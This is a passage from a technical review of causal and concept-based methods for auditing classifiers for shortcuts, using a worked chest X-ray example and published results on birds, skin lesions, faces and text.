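1. Replace each recorded concept with its average for the species.
2. Train a network to predict those averages from the image.
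3. Train a second model to predict the species from the first network's output.

For the cormorant, the corrected value for a green back was 0.11. With the correction, the right species was among the model's five best guesses for 49.3 per cent of photographs, up from 39.5 per cent. Bahadori and Heckerman also used simulated data, for which they knew the true concepts. The corrected values were closer to the true concepts than the uncorrected values were, and the bias in the uncorrected values persisted however much data they added.

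The method assumes that context is independent of the label, which is a serious limitation for an audit. This assumption is doubtful even for birds, since photographs of seabirds often show water. It is false in the X-ray example, because the hospital influences both the marker and the share of patients with pneumonia. If the marker contaminates the opacity column, averaging by diagnosis keeps much of the contamination. Shortcuts come from correlations with the label, so the method cannot remove the contamination that matters most to an auditor.

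The number of classes also matters, because the averages for different concepts can follow different patterns across 200 species but not across two classes. In the collection of 20,000 films, the corrected opacity value would be 0.15 + 0.70p and the corrected marker value 0.05 + 0.90p, where p is the network's estimated probability of pneumonia. Both values would rise and fall together, so the auditor could no longer separate their effects.

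### Screening the data before there is a model

With the label in place of the prediction, the same kind of table can show which shortcuts a dataset offers. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, score each recorded attribute on two properties. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label, measured by mutual information:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. In the collection of 20,000 films, H(Y) is one bit, and the marker has a utility of 0.71 bits and an opacity of 0.39.

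Detectability is how well a network can predict the attribute from the input. A classifier receives only the image, so an attribute that leaves no trace there cannot become a shortcut. Correlation between the attribute and the label can inflate this measure. Pavlak and colleagues invented an attribute that corresponded to nothing in the images and assigned it to skin images at random, but more often to malignant ones. Networks predicted it better than chance because they could recognise malignancy and guess the attribute from that. When the team measured detectability only among images with the same label, it fell to about zero for the invented attribute, while faint noise they had actually added to images remained detectable.

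They also planted visible artifacts in 36 combinations of artifact type and correlation strength. The method detected 32, and the other four all involved light image compression, which had almost no effect on the classifiers trained with it. Among artifacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to do more damage when they reversed the correlation.

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a later version from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that extends the method to text and tables. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (July 2026) reported its publication in the journal npj Digital Medicine. G-AUDIT measures detectability within each class only when the label influences the input, as a disease influences an X-ray. If the input influences the label instead, comparing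 cases with the same label can create a false correlation. For example, among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had a disease, even if wounds and disease are unrelated in general.

Their image test classified skin lesions as malignant or benign using ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs. Both scores are adjusted for chance, so values near 0 mean no information.

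| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The networks could recover each image's original height and width even though the team had resized all the images to the same dimensions. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that these attributes are proxies for the camera or the clinic. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed the top three attributes in the table.

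The text dataset contained 5,201 passages from medical records, which a model had to check for stigmatising language about patients. In two of the three tasks, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still treat groups differently, since all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women and about 95 per cent of the paediatric patients were Black. The third dataset contained 34,386 intensive-care records for predicting death. Many of its most detectable attributes were missing measurements, such as a missing temperature reading, which may reflect a hospital's practices as much as a patient's condition.

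An attribute can score high on both properties and still be relevant, as opacity would in the X-ray example. Drenkow and colleagues leave it to medical experts to separate useful signs from flaws in the data. The scores also don't show whether a particular classifier has learned a shortcut. To estimate how much a shortcut could lower performance, the team planted an obvious artificial mark with the same utility as a real attribute, trained classifiers on the altered data, then reversed the mark's correlation with the label. For the riskiest skin-image attributes, performance fell by about 0.2 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is an approximate worst case, since real attributes are harder to detect than the planted mark and their correlations rarely reverse completely.

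## Measuring the effect of a single concept on the prediction

A dataset can offer a shortcut that a classifier never takes. To find out whether a particular classifier relies on a concept, an auditor has to change the concept in the input and query the classifier again. Goyal and colleagues call the average result the Causal Concept Effect, or CaCE. They treat an image I as the output of a process g that turns concepts, plus some random detail, into pixels, and define the effect of concept C on classifier f as

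CaCE(C, f) = E_g[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

This is the concept effect from the X-ray example, with the subscript g added because the effect depends on how the concept is added to the image. For example, pasting the same metal token onto every film could change a classifier's prediction more or less than having technicians tape on tokens of various shapes.

For a single input x, the effect is a subtraction:

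effect on x = f(x with C = 1) − f(x with C = 0).

One of the two versions is usually the original input, and the other is a counterfactual that the auditor has to make. Averaging the effect over inputs gives the CaCE, but the effects on individual inputs are worth keeping because opposite effects can cancel out in the average. Both formulas assume that the auditor can change one concept without changing the others, which is impossible if, for example, two concepts exclude each other.

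### A difference of 0.63 and an effect of zero

It is tempting to skip the editing and compare the classifier's average output on inputs that have the concept with its average on inputs that do not. Goyal and colleagues call this difference ConExp:

ConExp(C, f) = E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0].

Take the collection of 20,000 films in which the marker agrees with the diagnosis 95 per cent of the time and opacity agrees with it 85 per cent of the time. Suppose a classifier predicts pneumonia exactly when a film shows opacity. Of the 10,000 films with a marker, 8,075 + 75 = 8,150 show opacity, so the classifier predicts pneumonia for a share of 0.815. Of the 10,000 without a marker, 425 + 1,425 = 1,850 show opacity, a share of 0.185. Therefore

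ConExp = 0.815 − 0.185 = 0.63.

Now put a marker on all 20,000 films. The lungs stay as they were, 10,000 films still show opacity, and the classifier predicts pneumonia for half of them. Removing every marker leaves the same half, so

CaCE = 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.

The 0.63 comes entirely from the correlation between marker and opacity in the collection.

### Covering the concept

The simplest way to take a concept out of an image is to cover it. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, automate this for any classifier that an auditor can query. Their method needs a pool of unlabelled images and SigLIP, a vision-language model that turns images and phrases into vectors that a program can compare. It has four steps:

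1. Retrieval. SigLIP turns a phrase such as "a photo of a person smiling" into a vector. The method corrects this vector for a general offset between text and images, separates it from the vectors of the other concepts, and picks the 50 images in the pool that lie closest to it.
2. Localisation. SigLIP divides each image into patches. The method selects those whose similarity to the concept exceeds μ + 1.5σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarities. This is about 7 per cent of the patches.
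3. Masking. The method covers the selected patches in seven ways: with a blur, black, white, an average colour, the opposite hue, random noise, or blurred noise. It keeps the version in which the change to the image's vector best matches the concept's vector.
4. Score. The score for one image is the prediction on the original minus the prediction on the masked copy. The overall score is the average over the retrieved images, divided by the standard deviation of their scores.

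The last step divides by the standard deviation to play down noisy concepts, so the overall score no longer measures the size of the effect. A concept with an average effect of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01 would score 2, while one with an average effect of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.40 would score 1. A shortcut that determines some predictions and has no influence on others could easily score low for the same reason, so an auditor should also read the undivided averages.

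Tokas and colleagues tested the method on three image classifiers they had trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and on COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes. As a reference, they blacked out each concept's outlined region in 100 images and averaged the change in the prediction. They then compared each method's ranking of the concepts with the reference ranking, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

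The comparison included two older methods, TCAV and the post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM). TCAV measures how sensitive a network's output is to movement along a concept activation vector. A PCBM is a simple model that imitates the classifier using concept scores as inputs, and its weights serve as the explanation.

| Data | Classifier | Hide and Seek | TCAV | Best of three PCBMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
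| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 0.615 | 0.319 | 0.208 |
| CelebA | ViT | 0.507 | 0.213 | 0.197 |
| CelebA | ConvNeXt | 0.421 | 0.192 | 0.291 |
| COCO-Stuff | ResNet-18 | 0.315 | 0.030 | 0.168 |
| COCO-Stuff | ViT | 0.342 | 0.085 | 0.211 |
| COCO-Stuff | ConvNeXt | 0.257 | 0.117 | 0.214 |

Hide and Seek agrees best with the reference in every row, although the agreement is weak on COCO-Stuff. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that the reference also comes from hiding regions, which might favour a method that does the same. They also chose SigLIP and 50 images because these gave the best agreement with that reference. When they replaced SigLIP with CLIP, an older vision-language model, and kept the other settings, the first figure in the table fell from 0.615 to 0.237, below TCAV. With the settings that suited CLIP best, it was 0.409. Changing the pool of images had less effect, with two other collections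 of faces giving 0.571 and 0.463. The lower figure came from photographs cropped so tightly that hats and necklaces were often out of the frame.

To answer their own objection, they ran a test whose reference does not involve masking. They added a solid block of colour, in a different colour for each class, to between 0 and 100 per cent of the training images and trained a new classifier at each percentage. The more images had the block, the more the classifier could rely on it instead of on real concepts, and the worse the classifier did on images without blocks. Scores for the real concepts should therefore fall too. The average size of Hide and Seek's scores followed the decline with a correlation of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, and the two PCBMs that did well on CelebA had negative correlations on COCO-Stuff. The paper is inconsistent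 about whether these figures cover four percentages or eleven, but the significance levels it reports are possible only with eleven.

This is good evidence that the scores respond to what a classifier uses. But the list of concepts did not include the coloured block, so the test cannot show that Hide and Seek would have found the shortcut. An average over all the concepts also cannot show whether they are in the right order.

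Masking has faults that no choice of fill removes completely. A black square in the corner of an X-ray is unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier may react to the square itself. A blur looks more natural but leaves much of the region's colour. Covering the mouth to hide a smile also hides any lipstick. Some concepts, such as a person's age or the sharpness of a photograph, have no region to cover. Tokas and colleagues say their method cannot handle abstract concepts such as lighting, although "blurry" is one of the concepts in their examples.

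### Redrawing the image

A generative model can change a concept in an image without leaving a hole. Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder that takes a concept value and a class as extra inputs. One of their methods uses it to generate pairs of new images from the same random numbers, changing only the concept. The other compresses a real image, flips the concept, rebuilds the image and compares the classifier's predictions for the original and rebuilt images.

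They tested both versions on three datasets for which they could make perfect counterfactuals. The first was the coloured bars, and the second was a set of coloured digits, on which both versions came within 0.01 of the true effect. For the third, they pasted an object onto photographs of bathrooms and showers, which are hard to tell apart. When they tried scenes that were easier to distinguish, the classifiers learned to ignore the object, which fits the suggestion that shortcuts are more likely when the real task is hard. The table covers the bars and the rooms, and its second column gives the percentage of images in each class that contain the concept.

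| Data | Concept in each class | True effect | Generated pairs | Edited real images | ConExp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60 / 40 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars | 99 / 1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99 / 50 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Rooms | 60 / 40 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Rooms | 99 / 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Rooms | 99 / 50 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

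ConExp overestimates the effect in every row, while the estimates from generated pairs are within 0.05 of the true value. Editing real images was much less reliable on these two datasets. It found about half of the effect in two rows and a tenth in another. This may be because it compares an original image with a rebuilt one, so any detail lost in rebuilding also affects the result. An auditor who needs the effect on one particular image still has to use the editing method.

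The generator can also learn the correlation under investigation. Goyal and colleagues warn that a model trained on street scenes might add cars when asked for bicycles. Similarly, a generator trained on the X-rays might whiten the lungs whenever it adds a marker. The score of a classifier that uses only the lungs would then rise, and the auditor would wrongly attribute the rise to the marker.

An auditor can check the estimated effects in two ways. The first is to treat the class itself as the concept, which should produce a large effect. The second is to add a random dummy concept, which should produce no effect. On coloured digits, the first check gave 0.152 out of a possible 0.2 and the second gave 0.003. Failing either check suggests that the estimates are badly wrong, but they can still be wrong if they pass both. The dummy concept is unrelated to everything else in the image, so the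 second check cannot detect when editing one concept also changes a correlated one.

### Starting from the prediction

The methods so far change a chosen concept and measure the prediction. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) instead change an image until the classifier's prediction falls, then use other classifiers to identify what changed.

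Write z for an autoencoder's compressed version of the image and D for the decoder that rebuilds it. The gradient of the classifier f_b shows how to alter z so that the prediction falls fastest:

z′ = z − λ · ∂f_b(D(z))/∂z.

Cohen and colleagues increase λ in steps until the prediction has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again. They then give the rebuilt original and the altered image to a second classifier f₁, trained to recognise some other attribute, and calculate

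relative change = [f₁(D(z′)) − f₁(D(z))] / [f_b(D(z′)) − f_b(D(z))].

A value near 1 means both outputs fell together, 0 means the second did not change, and a negative value means the second rose. Both images have been through the decoder, so we don't compare an original with a rebuilt copy.

To test this, they planted a shortcut by adding 0.3 times the output of a classifier for arched eyebrows to the output of a classifier for smiling. On the image they show, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. The measure therefore detected the shortcut, but 0.97 is not the share of the prediction that depends on eyebrows. With a weight of 0.3, eyebrows account for 0.3 × 0.97, or about 29 per cent, of the fall, so it would be a mistake to read the measure as a concept effect.

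Across 400 images per class, the results differed from the correlations in the data. "Male" and "big nose" had a low relative change, although they were strongly correlated in both the labels and the predictions. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" had a high relative change despite a weak correlation. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset for a training method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss. With this method, the relative change between the waterbird classifier and a classifier for water backgrounds was 0.25, compared with 0.35 after ordinary training. The score for telling the birds apart rose from 0.69 to 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing.

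Since the auditor does not choose the edit, the method can reveal a concept nobody suspected, if the auditor consults a classifier for it. That classifier may also have shortcuts. Cohen and colleagues imagine a cow classifier and a chicken classifier that both respond to beaches. Changing the beach changes both outputs, so the auditor might conclude that the cow classifier relies on chickens. The method can also miss features the autoencoder cannot reproduce, and theirs had trouble with birds. Although the paper describes its classifiers as black boxes, the method requires their gradients, which an auditor who can only query a model does not have.

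### Changing a text, or the model's record of it

Covering a region of a text makes little sense when the concept is the text's topic or tone. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that judges the sentiment of a news article about Donald Trump. An editor can easily delete the adjectives, but deleting Trump's name leaves an article that is still recognisably about him, and rewriting it about another politician would also change the topics and adjectives.

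Feder and colleagues considered rewriting by hand too expensive and automatic rewriting too unreliable. Language models have since removed much of the cost by writing more fluently, but an auditor still has to check that only the intended concept has changed, because rewriting a restaurant review to praise the food may also make its comments on the service more positive.

CausaLM leaves the text alone and removes the concept from the vectors that represent it. Feder and colleagues start from BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors, and train it further on two additional tasks. One makes the vectors useless for predicting the concept under study. The other preserves a control concept that is correlated with it, such as the remaining parts of speech when the concept is adjectives. The estimated effect is

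TReATE = average over texts x of ‖f(φ(x)) − f(φ₋(x))‖,

where φ(x) is the original vector for the text, φ₋(x) is the vector without the concept, and the double bars add up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the classes.

For adjectives in reviews, they could compare the estimate with the effect of actually deleting the adjectives.

| Correlation planted in the reviews | Effect of deleting adjectives | CausaLM | ConExp |
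|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 |
| Weak | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 |
| Strong | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 |

CausaLM's estimates are close to the true values. ConExp was too high for images but is far too low here, partly because it subtracts one average from another, whereas the other two columns add up the absolute change for each text. If deleting adjectives made angry reviews seem milder and happy ones less happy, the changes would add up in the first two columns but could cancel out in ConExp's.

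Removing one concept from a representation can also remove others. In tests on gender and race, Feder and colleagues tried an older technique that deletes a concept without protecting a control concept, and it substantially overestimated the effects. However, researchers can protect a control concept only if they know in advance which one to protect.

The method trains a separate classifier on each version of the vectors, so the two classifiers being compared may differ for reasons other than the missing concept. It also requires the training data, which makes it more useful to a developer who can retrain the model than to an outside auditor who receives a finished one.

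### Necessary, sufficient, or one of several

*Cause and Effect*, by Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili, examines whether the classifier could have reached its answer without the concept, which an average effect does not show. It calls a concept necessary for a class if every input that the network puts in the class has the concept, and sufficient if the network puts every input with the concept in the class. Two further relations cover the concept's absence. If none of the four relations holds, the concept is irrelevant to the class.

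To test these relations, they copy the later layers of the network, retrain the copy to detect the concept, and run both versions on a sample of unlabelled inputs. They then count the counter-examples to each relation and turn the counts into a score from 0 to 1. In one experiment, they printed captions on photographs of dogs and cats. When the captions in the training data always named the animal, the caption "dog" scored 0.98 as a necessary condition for the class "dog". When the captions were random words, all four scores were low.

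Their weakness is that they look for counter-examples without intervening. For the classifier that uses only opacity, 8,150 of the 10,000 films it classifies as pneumonia have a marker. The marker would therefore look close to necessary, even though the classifier does not use it. If the correlation were perfect, there would be no counter-examples. The sample in one of the caption experiments broke the correlation by including dogs and cats with both captions, but an ordinary audit set would not.

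Changing one concept at a time has a different limitation, which is that it can miss concepts the model uses. For example, a model C might predict pneumonia if a film shows opacity, a marker, or both. On a film with both, removing either one leaves the prediction unchanged, so each has an effect of zero on that film, even though the prediction depends only on these two concepts.

Tokas and colleagues applied Hide and Seek to a model that finds crop fields from two satellite images of the same land, one taken at planting and one at harvest. Hiding areas of mixed cultivation in only one image hardly affected the output, but hiding them in both affected it. They conclude that the model has learned how these areas change with the seasons. A simpler explanation is that either image alone provides enough evidence.

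Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, therefore look for sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that preserves the prediction when every other concept is erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. A set is minimal if no smaller part of it has the same effect. For model C and the film with both signs, the abductive explanations are {opacity} and {marker}, and the only contrastive explanation is {opacity, marker}. From the abductive explanation {marker}, the auditor learns that the marker alone is enough to produce the diagnosis.

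The method erases concepts from the network's activations, using concept vectors from CLIP and a linear map between CLIP's vectors and the network's. A list of 300 concepts has 2³⁰⁰ subsets, too many to check separately, so the method assumes that restoring an erased concept never turns the network away from its original prediction. Under this assumption, one run of the network's final layers is enough to check a set. The assumption fails if a concept counts against the predicted class, though reported experiments support it.

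The method can produce far more explanations than anyone could read, averaging more than 10,000 per image in one case. But ten or fewer were enough to cover all the images in most of the groups studied, such as all correctly classified photographs of cats.

Some of the most common explanations contained irrelevant concepts. One set for ships was boat, sausage, wreck and sea, and one for satellite images of annual crops was "fairy" alone. The "fairy" vector must represent something other than fairies. The result shows that a direction in the activations can affect the prediction, but not which concept that direction represents. Canizales and colleagues likewise suspect that the many implausible explanations for one type of network may come from the linear map rather than from how the network makes predictions.

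### Estimating an effect when a concept is missing from the record

An auditor who cannot edit the inputs has to estimate effects from recorded concepts and predictions, and a missing concept column distorts the estimates. Without the opacity column, the marker appeared to have an effect of 0.48 on model A. *MCCE* (Gao and Chen, 2024) tries to compensate for missing columns with information from the input.

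The method turns each input into a vector H and subtracts the part of H that the recorded concepts can predict. The remainder provides "pseudo-concepts", which are uncorrelated with the recorded concepts. A linear model then approximates the classifier's output from the recorded concepts and the pseudo-concepts.

Suppose that H contains opacity and the auditor has recorded only the marker. In the first X-ray collection, opacity appears on 80 per cent of marked films and 20 per cent of unmarked ones, so the marker predicts it as 0.2 + 0.6 · M. The pseudo-concept is the rest, P = O − 0.2 − 0.6 · M. Model A, whose formula is 0.10 + 0.80 · O, then becomes

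Ŷ = 0.26 + 0.48 · M + 0.80 · P.

The fit is perfect, and the marker still has a coefficient of 0.48. Adding a column uncorrelated with the marker cannot change the marker's coefficient in a linear fit.

The estimate for a single film can nevertheless be right, because Gao and Chen's formula recalculates the pseudo-concept after the change. A film with opacity and a marker has P = 0.2 and a score of 0.26 + 0.48 + 0.16 = 0.90. If the auditor sets the marker to absent, P becomes 0.8 and the score is 0.26 + 0.64 = 0.90, so the estimated effect is correctly zero. Gao and Chen also present the coefficients as a general explanation of the classifier, but in this example an auditor who relied on the marker's coefficient would wrongly conclude that model A uses the marker. Even the estimate for one film is right only because H contained the missing concept.

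Gao and Chen tested MCCE on CEBaB, a dataset of restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change one aspect (food, service, noise or ambiance) at a time. With two of the four aspects unrecorded, MCCE's average error for a classifier based on BERT was 1.02, compared with 1.29 for a simpler model without pseudo-concepts. The best competing method had an error of 1.01, but it has to learn from pairs of original and rewritten reviews, which MCCE does not need. CEBaB was the only public dataset they knew of with the rewritten inputs this test requires, so they could not check whether MCCE works for images or for longer lists of concepts.

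## Learning a concept graph from a black box's predictions

An auditor who cannot edit a classifier's inputs may still be able to collect a table of each input's concepts and the classifier's prediction. Causal discovery infers a causal graph from this table to distinguish concepts that influence the prediction from those that are only correlated with concepts that do.

### Two meanings of "concept graph"

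Researchers use the term "concept graph" for two different things. In *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*, Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2021) build structural concept graphs, whose nodes are recurring parts of an image. For a fire engine, these are the grille, the bumper, a wheel and the ladder. Every part has an edge to every other part, and each edge holds the two parts' positions and a learned number for how strongly one depends on the other. A second network learns to reproduce the classifier's predictions from these graphs, which lets Ge and colleagues calculate how much each part and edge contributed. When a classifier mistook a fire engine for an ambulance, the wheels counted against "fire engine" and in favour of "ambulance".

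*A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes similar graphs that connect groups of units in successive layers of a network, or object parts that a network tends to detect together.

The other kind of concept graph is causal and includes the prediction as a node. An arrow from "marker" to the prediction means that adding or removing the marker would change the prediction. An auditor looking for shortcuts needs this information, which an edge between a wheel and a bumper doesn't provide.

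### From a table to a graph

Sani and colleagues learn the causal kind of graph in five steps:

1. Record the concepts for every input and run the classifier on every input.
2. Add a column for the prediction Ŷ, and leave out the label Y, so that the graph describes the classifier instead of the disease.
3. Specify that the prediction cannot cause any concept.
4. Test each pair of columns for independence, first over all inputs and then among inputs that share the same values in other columns.
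5. Use the results to delete edges and to work out the direction of those that remain.

The last two steps use an existing algorithm, Fast Causal Inference (FCI). It starts with an edge between every pair of columns. When it finds that two columns are independent, it deletes their edge and records which other concepts it had to hold fixed.

FCI uses these notes to help determine the direction of edges. Suppose A and C each have an edge to B but not to each other. If B caused either of them, A and C would be correlated unless FCI held B fixed. So if they are independent when B is not held fixed, B causes neither, and FCI puts an arrowhead at B on both edges. Similar rules determine the marks at more of the edges' ends. FCI leaves a small circle at any end where the data fit both possibilities.

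The result is a partial ancestral graph. It is "ancestral" because an arrow means that one variable is a cause of the other, possibly through intermediate steps, and "partial" because some ends stay undecided. Four things can appear between a concept and the prediction:

| In the graph | Meaning | Does the concept influence the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| concept → prediction | The concept is a cause | Yes |
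| concept ○→ prediction | The concept is a cause, or the two share a hidden common cause, or both | Possibly |
| concept ↔ prediction | The two share a hidden common cause | No |
| no edge | The two are independent once certain other concepts are held fixed | Not directly, though it may act through another recorded concept |

Only the plain arrow supports the claim that a concept influences the prediction. None of the marks shows how large the influence is. Measuring that requires a separate estimate, such as the Causal Concept Effect.

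### The marker with and without an opacity column

In the X-ray example, model A uses only opacity and model B uses only the marker. Suppose the auditor sees a yes-or-no answer instead of a score, and small unrecorded details of each film make the answers vary. Model A then answers "pneumonia" for 90 per cent of films with opacity and 10 per cent of clear ones. Model B gives that answer for 74 per cent of films with a marker and 26 per cent of those without.

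| Films | Model A answers "pneumonia" | Model B answers "pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|
| All with a marker | 74% | 74% |
| All without | 26% | 26% |
| Opacity, marker | 90% | 74% |
| Opacity, no marker | 90% | 26% |
| Clear, marker | 10% | 74% |
| Clear, no marker | 10% | 26% |

Over all films, the marker is correlated with both models' predictions, so FCI keeps the edge between the marker and each prediction after the first round of tests. Model A's figure is 90 per cent among films with opacity and 10 per cent among clear films, with or without a marker. FCI therefore deletes the edge between the marker and model A's prediction. For model B, it keeps the marker's edge and deletes the one between opacity and the prediction.

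The remaining edge for model A is opacity ○→ prediction. The auditor can resolve the circle by adding the fact that markers and opacity do not cause each other, so a hidden cause (here the hospital) must connect them. If only another hidden cause connected opacity to the prediction, opacity would be an effect of both hidden causes, and comparing films with the same opacity would create a correlation between the marker and the prediction. The table shows no such correlation, so the edge becomes opacity → prediction.

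Without the opacity column, only the first two rows of the table are left, and they are the same for both models. FCI draws marker ○→ prediction for both, which is correct, but the auditor can't tell from it which model uses the marker. The simpler PC algorithm assumes that the table contains every common cause. Given the rule that predictions cause nothing, it would draw marker → prediction for both models, wrongly reporting a shortcut in model A. Errors in the opacity column cause similar problems for both algorithms.

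Even if nobody records opacity, another variable can sometimes reveal whether a model uses the marker. Suppose the file records the shift, technicians on the night shift often skip the marker, and night patients are no sicker than others. Model A ignores markers, so its predictions are independent of the shift. The marker is still connected to both, so FCI draws marker ↔ prediction. Model B predicts "pneumonia" less often at night because fewer films have markers, and this difference disappears among films with the same marker value. Since a marker cannot cause a night shift, FCI draws marker → prediction.

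### Tests on shapes, birds and chest X-rays

Sani and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data from which they could deliberately leave out a concept. They generated 5,000 black-and-white images containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles. Only vertical bars and circles affected the label. Their formula made the label positive for 38 per cent of images with neither, 78 per cent with only a circle, 88 per cent with only a vertical bar, and 98 per cent with both. Rectangles were more common in images with a horizontal bar or a circle, so they correlated with the label without affecting it.

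A network trained on these images reached an accuracy of 81 per cent, which is about the highest possible with labels this random. The table for FCI left out the circles. The resulting graph showed the vertical bar as a possible cause of the prediction. It also contained rectangle ↔ prediction, a double-headed arrow which correctly showed that a common cause of the two was missing from the table. The horizontal bar made this arrow possible, as the night shift did, because it was related to the rectangle but not to the prediction once the vertical bar was known.

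The next test used the bird photographs with 312 recorded attributes. Sani and colleagues combined the species into nine groups and the attributes into 26 broader ones, then trained a network that classified 87 per cent of its test images correctly. They ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data and counted how often it identified each attribute as a cause or possible cause. It identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape most often.

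For comparison, the researchers applied LIME and SHAP, two methods that measure how much each part of an input contributes to a prediction, and got heatmaps that highlighted the bird's body. A table with a column for each concept can separate wing shape from wing pattern, which a heatmap cannot do because both occupy the same pixels.

The third test by Sani and colleagues is the closest to the X-ray example. They took 120 chest X-rays with pneumonia and 119 without, and trained a network that classified about 75 per cent of its test images correctly. The table had seven columns of findings from radiologists' reports. Across 100 resampled versions of the table, the findings that most consistently appeared as causes or possible causes of the prediction were atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue), infiltration (a hazy area) and effusion (fluid around the lung). Nodules, which have little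 to do with pneumonia, did not stand out, and the researchers found this reassuring.

The choice of films makes the result less reassuring. The films without pneumonia all came from patients whose reports listed no findings, so all seven columns were zero for those films, and only films with pneumonia could show a finding. Any network that recognised pneumonia somewhat better than chance, even from a scanner artifact, would therefore make predictions correlated with common findings. The table had no column for the scanner, so FCI could not have held it fixed. Sani and colleagues acknowledge that columns for lighting or scanner settings might have been informative.

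Nobody knows the true graph for a real classifier, but an auditor can check individual arrows by editing inputs. If editing a concept does not change the prediction, the arrow from that concept to the prediction is probably wrong. Sani and colleagues mention a case where an edit did change the prediction. An image-labelling service from Google labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a gun, and the label changed to "monocular" when someone crudely lightened the skin.

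### How the independence tests can mislead

With unlimited data, FCI's marks are correct if two assumptions hold. The first, the Markov condition, is that variables are independent wherever the true graph implies they are. The second, faithfulness, is that every independence in the data comes from the graph's structure rather than numerical coincidence.

Effects that cancel out violate faithfulness. Suppose that the share of films for which model D answers "pneumonia" is

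0.40 + 0.50 · O − 0.30 · M.

This model relies on the marker, since adding one lowers the share by 30 percentage points. But opacity appears on 80 per cent of films with a marker and 20 per cent of those without. The average with a marker is therefore 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, and the average without is 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.50. FCI would find the marker and the prediction independent in the first round of tests and delete the edge between them. Exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but approximate cancellation is enough to make a test on a small audit set miss the dependence.

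Small samples cause a more general problem, because FCI deletes an edge whenever a test fails to find a significant correlation. Suppose a model answers "pneumonia" for about half of 200 films from the same two hospitals, and does so 10 percentage points more often when a marker is present, at the same level of opacity. A test at the usual 5 per cent threshold would detect the marker's influence only about one time in five. The marker's arrow would usually be missing, and the auditor might take that as evidence that the model ignores markers.

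Holding several concepts fixed makes the groups even smaller. Back pattern in the bird data has five possible values, and four attributes like that make 625 combinations, so the 3,538 images average fewer than six per combination. Sani and colleagues therefore held at most four attributes fixed at a time. This limit reduces the number of unreliable tests, but FCI may keep an edge it could have deleted by holding a fifth attribute fixed.

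Independence tests can also fail when the prediction is an exact function of a concept. In its original form, model A gives every film with opacity a score of 0.90 and every other film 0.10, so opacity never varies among films with the same score. An auditor who held the score fixed would conclude that marker and opacity are independent and delete the edge between them, although the hospitals make them correlated. The auditor can avoid this by never holding the prediction fixed when testing two concepts, which is safe because the prediction causes neither.

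No such remedy exists if two concepts always occur together. If every film with a marker showed opacity and no other film did, holding either concept fixed would also fix the other. Each concept would then test as independent of the prediction given the other, and FCI could delete both arrows. Sani and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that no concept completely determines another. An auditor can check that assumption by counting how often each combination of concepts occurs.

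### Asking people to name what a heatmap highlights

The method needs a table whose columns someone must choose. *CHIME* (Biswas, Corti and colleagues, 2022) gives this task to paid online workers. A heatmap first picks out the parts of an image that seem to matter to the classifier. The workers then name the object in the highlighted patch, its colour and its shape. In the study, 58 people completed the task and the team collected 565 annotations of 275 images.

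CHIME builds its causal graph either from a template or with a pairwise algorithm. In the template, an object influences its colour and shape, and all three influence the prediction. The pairwise algorithm infers the direction of influence between two variables from their data. In both cases, linear regression then estimates the size of each concept's effect.

To test the method, Biswas and colleagues trained networks on photographs of kitchen utensils, giving each class its own colours. With the template, one network's strongest concepts for dinner cutlery were light bronze (0.74) and black (0.32), the colours they had planted. For teaspoons, the planted yellow background scored 0.43, just below green (0.46), the background of another class. For fish slices, none of the planted colours were among the five strongest concepts, but blue was, the background of a few odd images the team had added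 to the class. Planted shapes were harder to recover than colours, partly because workers found them harder to describe.

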